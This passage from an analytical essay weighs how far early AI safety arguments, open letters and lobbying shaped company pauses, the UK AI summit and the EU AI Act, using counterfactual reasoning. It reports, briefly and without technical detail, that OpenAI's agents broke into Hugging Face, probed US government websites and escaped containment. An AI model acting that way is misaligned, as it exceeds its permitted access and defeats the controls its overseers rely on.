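| 25 September | OpenAI discloses unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites and announces a wider pause |
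| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to both the breach and Astra's possible "critical" rating. OpenAI had already pledged in its safety framework to pause development at that level until it could build better controls, so that pledge, rather than the breach, could explain the pause.

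Right after the breach, before Astra was rated, OpenAI stopped some models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. The breach alone would not explain why this rule applied to Astra in particular, so the framework seems to have shaped the response. But OpenAI might well have paused without it, since few companies would carry on as normal after their software had broken into another company.

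The breach alone does not explain why OpenAI chose to pause rather than only tighten its controls. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents (article on Rep. Lieu's website, 2026). Yet Anthropic judged that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The comparison is rough because the incidents differed in seriousness.

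The immediate cause of OpenAI's training pause in September was a failure of containment. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's argument that its training was safe had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Public pressure is the main rival explanation. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, while lawmakers and experts were calling for a slowdown. But *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September, before that disclosure. OpenAI may have stopped one training run on the 20th and the others later. Internal messages showing when it decided on the wider pause would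 help distinguish the two explanations.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for a company's decision to pause. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI kill switch" bill, but President Trump had said that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A company might still have paused to head off a future law.

The pauses were also limited. In August OpenAI kept working on products and smaller training runs, although its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI did accept a real burden, since the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Six months earlier Karnofsky had written that no leading company would slow AI development significantly on its own because of such a policy. The two pauses totalled 25 days and both followed incidents, so they do not clearly contradict his claim.

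Early AI safety researchers had warned that an AI pursuing a goal might evade people's control, and the breach was evidence that they were right. Their warnings probably influenced the pauses indirectly, through the framework and the researchers who helped OpenAI interpret what had happened. Without the warnings, OpenAI would probably still have stopped to repair its security, but it might not have demanded more evidence that its models were trying to do what people wanted. Similarly, in the ozone case, the hole made action urgent, and governments knew what to do because of the earlier theory.

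### Six companies and no clean comparison

Synthetic control would be a poor way to measure these effects. Suppose that a researcher wants to know what Anthropic's framework did and uses the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum as the donor pool. Even if Anthropic changed far more than any of them, the smallest possible p-value would be

1 / 6 ≈ 0.17.

Using all 16 companies that made promises to the White House would lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.06, and using the 20 that made the Seoul promise would lower it just to 0.05. But most of the added companies are poor matches for Anthropic, and there is no long record of safety practices before 2023 to match them on.

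Spillover is a worse problem. Suppose that without any frameworks every company would have spent 25 units on safety. Anthropic adopts a framework and spends 50, and the others copy it and spend 40. The synthetic control gives an effect of 50 − 40 = 10 units, although the framework raised Anthropic's spending by 25. The more Anthropic persuaded its competitors, the less effective its framework would appear. People also carry ideas between companies. Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to start using real human feedback, and later left to start Anthropic.

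There is no donor pool of unaffected companies for estimating the effect of the early arguments as a whole. Readers of those arguments helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other large companies compete with these three and hire from them.

A comparison within one company would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's strongest filters covered chemical and biological weapons but not every harmful subject. If the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 60% to 10% on the covered subjects and from 60% to 40% on others, the estimated effect of the filters would be

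(60 − 10) − (60 − 40) = 30 percentage points.

Researchers would need test results from before and after May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters. The estimate would be too high if staff had neglected the other subjects to work on the covered ones. The estimate also would not show whether Anthropic would have built the filters without the framework, so researchers would need records of why the company prioritized them.

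Other useful data would include quarterly figures for safety staff and computing power, dated minutes of decisions to pause or release a model, and earlier drafts of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and a published log of changes would make such cases easier to judge. Before signing a commitment, companies could also record what they already plan to do, which would give researchers a counterfactual written before anyone knew the outcome.

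### Influential or only right

In 2026 people in and around effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, argued over whether the AI safety community had changed much or had only been right about how important AI would become. Sceptics point out that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had long since spread the idea of dangerous AI. They also argue that companies would have studied safety anyway, since customers want reliable products, not systems that nobody understands.

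Defenders reply that the community supplied many of the staff at government safety institutes and at outside testers such as METR, often for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. They add that even work others would eventually have done is more valuable when done earlier. They also credit Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, with more or less founding the study of what happens inside neural networks. Sceptics answer that institutes and research papers are only intermediate steps, and that nobody has shown they reduced the danger.

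The argument about customers fits some practices much better than others. It is convincing for RLHF, which made products easier to use. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that all 16 companies reported what their models could do, since those reports help advertise the models. It does not explain why OpenAI had a safety team before it had customers, or why Anthropic kept filters that annoyed some paying customers.

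## Government policy on AI

People who worried about AI could change a company's practices by working there, but to change government policy they mostly had to persuade officials from outside, through open letters, private meetings and campaigns. Two letters in 2023 attracted the most attention, and several governments acted on AI within months. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the letters, so officials could also see how capable AI was becoming.

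### Two letters and a chatbot

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so it drew partly on the early AI safety arguments. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

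On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no particular policy, but this also makes it difficult to judge whether it succeeded.

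No company paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and the institute's review of the following year, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), concedes that companies had if anything sped up. The review also lists a US executive order on AI, a British summit and the EU's AI Act as welcome developments. It gives the order of events but doesn't estimate what governments would have done without the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, makes the more specific claim that UNESCO had used the letter to urge countries to move faster on its AI ethics principles. This effect is plausible but small, since UNESCO already had the principles.

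The larger claims have a serious timing problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Murray, writing for the University of California, reports that it had more than 100 million users by January. GPT-4 followed on 14 March, eight days before the pause letter. Any comparison of policy before and after the letter therefore also includes the effects of the public's introduction to modern AI. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT at about the same time as the letter, but over privacy and security, as Wang (2025) notes in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Peking University. Simply counting government actions in the weeks after the letter would credit the letter with this ban.

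ChatGPT also helped bring about the letters, because far fewer people would have signed them a year earlier. It is therefore reasonable to imagine a history with ChatGPT but without the letters, but not one with the letters but without ChatGPT, because the parts of a counterfactual history must be consistent with each other.

When the date of a policy doesn't show whether chatbots or early warnings prompted it, the content can help. Policies prompted by alarm about chatbots should cover privacy, copyright and false information. Policies prompted by the early AI safety arguments should cover loss of control of AI and tests for dangerous abilities before release. This method is imperfect, because an official might have started worrying about control just from using GPT-4. However, officials could learn from the letters, but not from using ChatGPT, that famous scientists feared extinction.

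### Britain's summit

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in funding.

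Sunak's meeting with the three companies took place six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain how existential risk got onto his agenda. The pause letter or the visitors could have put it there. All three companies had founders who had known the early arguments for years, and the arguments may have reached Sunak through them without any campaign. The joint statement doesn't record who raised the subject, but minutes or briefing notes from the days before the meeting might.

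Sunak announced the summit in June, and two advisers, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black, led the preparations. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" at the time, and mentions both the extinction statement and the rise of chatbots. Also in June, the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI". His appointment is better evidence that the government accepted the warnings than anything Sunak said in public, because it gave a budget and staff to someone who had already published his views. It is not conclusive, because the government may have chosen him for his knowledge of the industry.

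An international meeting on AI would probably have taken place within a year or two anyway. The G7 countries had already agreed to cooperate on AI safety, and in April members of the European Parliament had called for a summit. The subject of the British summit is harder to explain without the early arguments. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that in October Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in November, used similar words. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's discussions, which began with misuse of the most advanced AI and included a session on losing control of it, an agenda that a government worried only about ChatGPT would have been unlikely to choose.

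In May, the British government's AI taskforce was meant partly to improve Britain's own AI and its public services, and partly to work on safety. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. The government had promised the taskforce's funding before the extinction statement appeared, so the early arguments and the people who held them probably influenced what the taskforce did more than whether it existed.

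Critics and campaigners agree that arguments about existential risk influenced policy. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains that existential risk became the main focus in 2023, often at the expense of present harms, and cites a *Politico* article entitled "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups benefit from a story of great influence, which gives campaigners credit and critics a scandal.

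The institute survived, but the warnings' effect on government priorities weakened. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. However, *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) says the new government's January 2025 action plan presented AI as critical to economic growth. Ministers still acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, but it was no longer central to what they said about the technology. Measuring the effect of the warnings in November 2023 would therefore give a much larger figure than measuring it two years later.

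### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do many tasks. Wang traces how successive drafts dealt with the problem.

| Date | Draft | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
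|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Member states, under Slovenia | Not automatically covered |
| June 2022 | Member states, under France | Covered, with some of the duties for high-risk AI |
| December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Covered, but with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Strict duties for powerful "foundation models", including open-source ones |
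| December 2023 | Provisional agreement | Basic duties for most models, extra duties for the most powerful |

The French draft came five months before ChatGPT and nine months before the pause letter, so neither can have prompted these rules. Safety campaigners may still have contributed to them, since the Future of Life Institute says it supported the Act. Wang focuses on companies and does not test this. Comparing the French draft line by line with campaigners' submissions from 2021 and early 2022 would give the most useful evidence on whether campaigners influenced the Act.

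The pause letter is a more plausible cause of the stricter text of June 2023. In April, twelve of the members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the Act, from across the political groups, published their own open letter. They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with its core message, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a global summit. Fox News described their letter as "almost in direct response" to the pause letter.

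The members' citation of the pause letter is excellent evidence that they noticed its warning, fair evidence that they accepted part of it, and weak evidence that it changed the law. They wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement, had prompted them to reflect on their work. Wang cites a news report of 14 March, eight days before the pause letter, that the Parliament's leading negotiators had proposed duties for general-purpose AI. Suppose the probability that members would cite the letter was 0.6 if it had made the rules stricter and 0.3 if it had not, since politicians often mention famous letters anyway. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, which would raise a 25% belief in the letter's influence only to 40%.

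### Why the final text was weaker

Companies lobbied heavily throughout. Wang counts 287 meetings about the Act that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports almost the same share and finds that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on the Act were with corporate interests. It also obtained 134 pages of proposed changes that Meta had sent to EU governments.

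However, the number of meetings is a poor guide to influence. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings, and three months later the Parliament adopted its strictest text. The rules weakened only in the second half of the year, which Wang attributes to two small European companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

Mistral was founded in April 2023. One of its shareholders, Cédric O, had favoured stricter AI rules as France's minister for digital affairs but opposed them after leaving office. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with senior German politicians between June and November, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding rules on foundation models. Eleven days later, a compromise text limited the stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.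 The final negotiations in December lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, which, according to Wang, still excluded every model except GPT-4.

Wang tests three explanations for why the small companies succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed. Wang rejects the first, that the small companies made different arguments, because both groups warned that strict rules would harm Europe's competitiveness. There is only indirect evidence for the second, that officials found the small companies more credible because they were European. Wang finds most support for the third, that they had privileged access to their own governments. But this finding rests partly on a lack of public records of American companies lobbying those governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the American companies' executives met heads of state before the negotiations.

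France and Germany might have opposed the rules even if Mistral and Aleph Alpha had said nothing, because both countries wanted successful AI companies of their own. They also benefited from the timing. Spain was due to hand over the chairmanship of the talks at the end of December, and European elections were coming in June, so negotiators who wanted a law had to settle quickly.

The threshold in the final rule is ambiguous evidence of campaigners' influence. The Future of Life Institute had suggested in March that the amount of computation used in training could determine which models to pause. But Microsoft also recommended a computing threshold that October, and a high threshold suits companies whose models fall below it.

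Lobbying also does not fully explain the agreement. Three of the EU's largest countries opposed any binding rules on foundation models, but the Parliament insisted on some, and the agreement included them. Records of who was advising the Parliament's negotiators in November would therefore be better evidence of the campaigners' influence than the better-known letters from the spring.

### Companies as a rival explanation

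The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a broader search for corporate influence by researchers there and at three other universities. They read 100 news stories published around the negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of what they call corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public, and sorted them into 27 patterns. Among the most common were attempts to shape how officials think about regulation, especially the claim that it stifles innovation. Others included disputed readings of copyright and privacy law, and officials who later took jobs in the industry.

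The study shows that companies tried to influence policy often and in many ways. It does not measure whether they succeeded, and it draws no causal conclusion. The count of 249 attempts would be the same if all of them had failed. The study also did not count attempts by safety campaigners in the same stories, so the figure cannot show which side was more active.

Corporate influence can explain why rules ended up weaker than campaigners wanted, as in the EU. Some critics also use it to explain why governments discussed extinction at all, arguing that company heads preferred talk of a distant danger to questions about their present conduct. Sunak's meeting with company heads is consistent with that theory, but it is equally consistent with their being sincerely worried about extinction.

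Altman's actions that week suggest that a company can promote a warning while resisting the rules that might follow from it. On 24 May, the day of the meeting with Sunak, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later, and by the end of the month he had signed the extinction statement. AI Now adds that within fifteen months he went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against a minor safety provision. A signature on a warning is therefore poor evidence of support for a policy, though none of this proves that he was insincere about the danger, since someone can fear AI and still think a particular law is bad.

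### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, though Nolan reports that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them, a risk similar to one Yudkowsky had warned about two decades earlier. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

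The statement came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the breach may well have led some people to sign it. But the breach cannot be the source of the idea, because Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI research that AI was speeding up.

By then the US government was restricting AI models, though it had not adopted the campaigners' programme. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of what it could do. No government had gone as far after the letters of 2023. The administration was hostile to most regulation but apparently responded to evidence of a model's abilities. Safety researchers may deserve some indirect credit, since they had long promoted the testing that produces such evidence.

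The companies' heads then went further than their employees. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed it, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

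Several of these proposals resemble the pause letter's demands for audits and regulators, but that does not show that the letter persuaded anyone. Altman and Musk were already discussing the danger in 2015. By 2026, AI had begun doing much of the companies' own research and had escaped their control in tests. Sacks's objection is also a rival explanation, because rules that slow every company protect whoever is ahead. One test of the companies' motives would be whether they still support a law after legislators add provisions that burden the leaders more than their competitors.

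### How advocacy groups measure their own effect

Campaigners need to know whether they are making a difference long before anyone can trace a law's history, so they rely on things they can count. ControlAI counts the British parliamentarians who have publicly backed its campaign. This is a better measure than the number of meetings held, because politicians risk some embarrassment by signing. But ControlAI also wants an independent regulator, licences for training models above 10²⁵ calculations and a power to prohibit superintelligent AI, and a politician can endorse a general statement without supporting any of these. Its list of supporters also got longer while the British government was emphasising economic growth more. The government might have moved further in that direction without the campaign, but there is no way to tell from the list.

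The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, kept unusually full records before it ran out of money. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. Three offices accepted its proposed changes to their draft bills. A congressman it had supported later sent AI companies a letter with wording similar to that of its candidate survey. A former employee later admitted that nobody really knew what effect the group had had.

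The records are nevertheless of very unequal value. Meetings and briefings measure effort. An endorsement usually comes after a sponsor has decided to introduce a bill, so it can affect only the bill's chances. The accepted changes are much better evidence, because there is a draft from before the group's suggestion and another from after it. Even so, a changed draft has little effect unless it becomes law. If each of the three bills had a 5% chance of passing, and there was an 80% chance that nobody else would have suggested the same change, the expected number of laws the group improved is

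3 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.12.

These probabilities are invented, but the group could have made its own estimates at the time, and those would have been more informative to its funders than a count of meetings. The calculation leaves out relationships that might have been useful later, and the former employee considered building them the main purpose of the work.

The group's loss of funding is not reliable evidence of whether it had any effect. The former employee estimated that less than 3% of spending on AI safety went to advocacy, and argued that funders favour projects with quick, concrete results. Others blamed the group's closure on its hasty hiring. Funders also reasonably worry that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, a harm that would not show up in a count of successes.

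Groups that worked on the same law can each claim full credit for it, so a funder who adds up the claims of five organisations may count one law five times. The funder can avoid this by asking what would have happened without each group. But if the groups together did more than was needed to pass the law, no single group will seem to have mattered, so the funder also has to ask what would have happened without any of the five.

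### A comparison across states

Comparing countries is unlikely to work because policies spread quickly between them. A researcher could build a synthetic Britain from rich countries whose leaders had no early meeting with AI companies, and estimate whether it would have created a safety institute. But 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and several soon set up institutes of their own. Legal details also spread quickly. The US executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the European compromise text three weeks later used the same number.

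US states suit an experiment because there are 50 of them and their institutions are similar. Campaigners could choose 25 states at random, brief legislators there for two years, and leave the other 25 alone. They would then compare how many states in each group had a bill introduced on the most advanced AI.

| | 25 briefed states | 25 other states |
|---|---|---|
| Bills without any campaign | 5 | 5 |
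| Bills with the campaign | 12 | 8 |

The researchers would see only the bottom row, and would credit the campaign with 12 − 8 = 4 extra bills. But it produced seven extra bills in the briefed states and three in the others, where legislators had copied their neighbours, so the simple comparison misses six of the ten. With so few states, a gap of 12 to 8 could also easily arise by chance.

The campaigners could measure part of the spillover by randomly choosing some regions where they would brief nobody, then briefing only half of the states in each remaining region. If unbriefed states with briefed neighbours introduced more bills than states in the untouched regions, the difference would be an estimate of how much the campaign had affected states it didn't brief. Using legislators' votes and sponsorships as the outcome, instead of whole states' bills, would provide more data.

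This design would not capture influence that reaches every state at once, such as a story in a national newspaper. A Californian law also has this kind of influence, because many of the leading companies are based in California and tend to follow its rules everywhere. Other states may copy such a law or decide that they no longer need one. Like the experiments with headlines, the design also measures only the effect of one more message, because legislators in all 50 states have already heard that AI might be dangerous.
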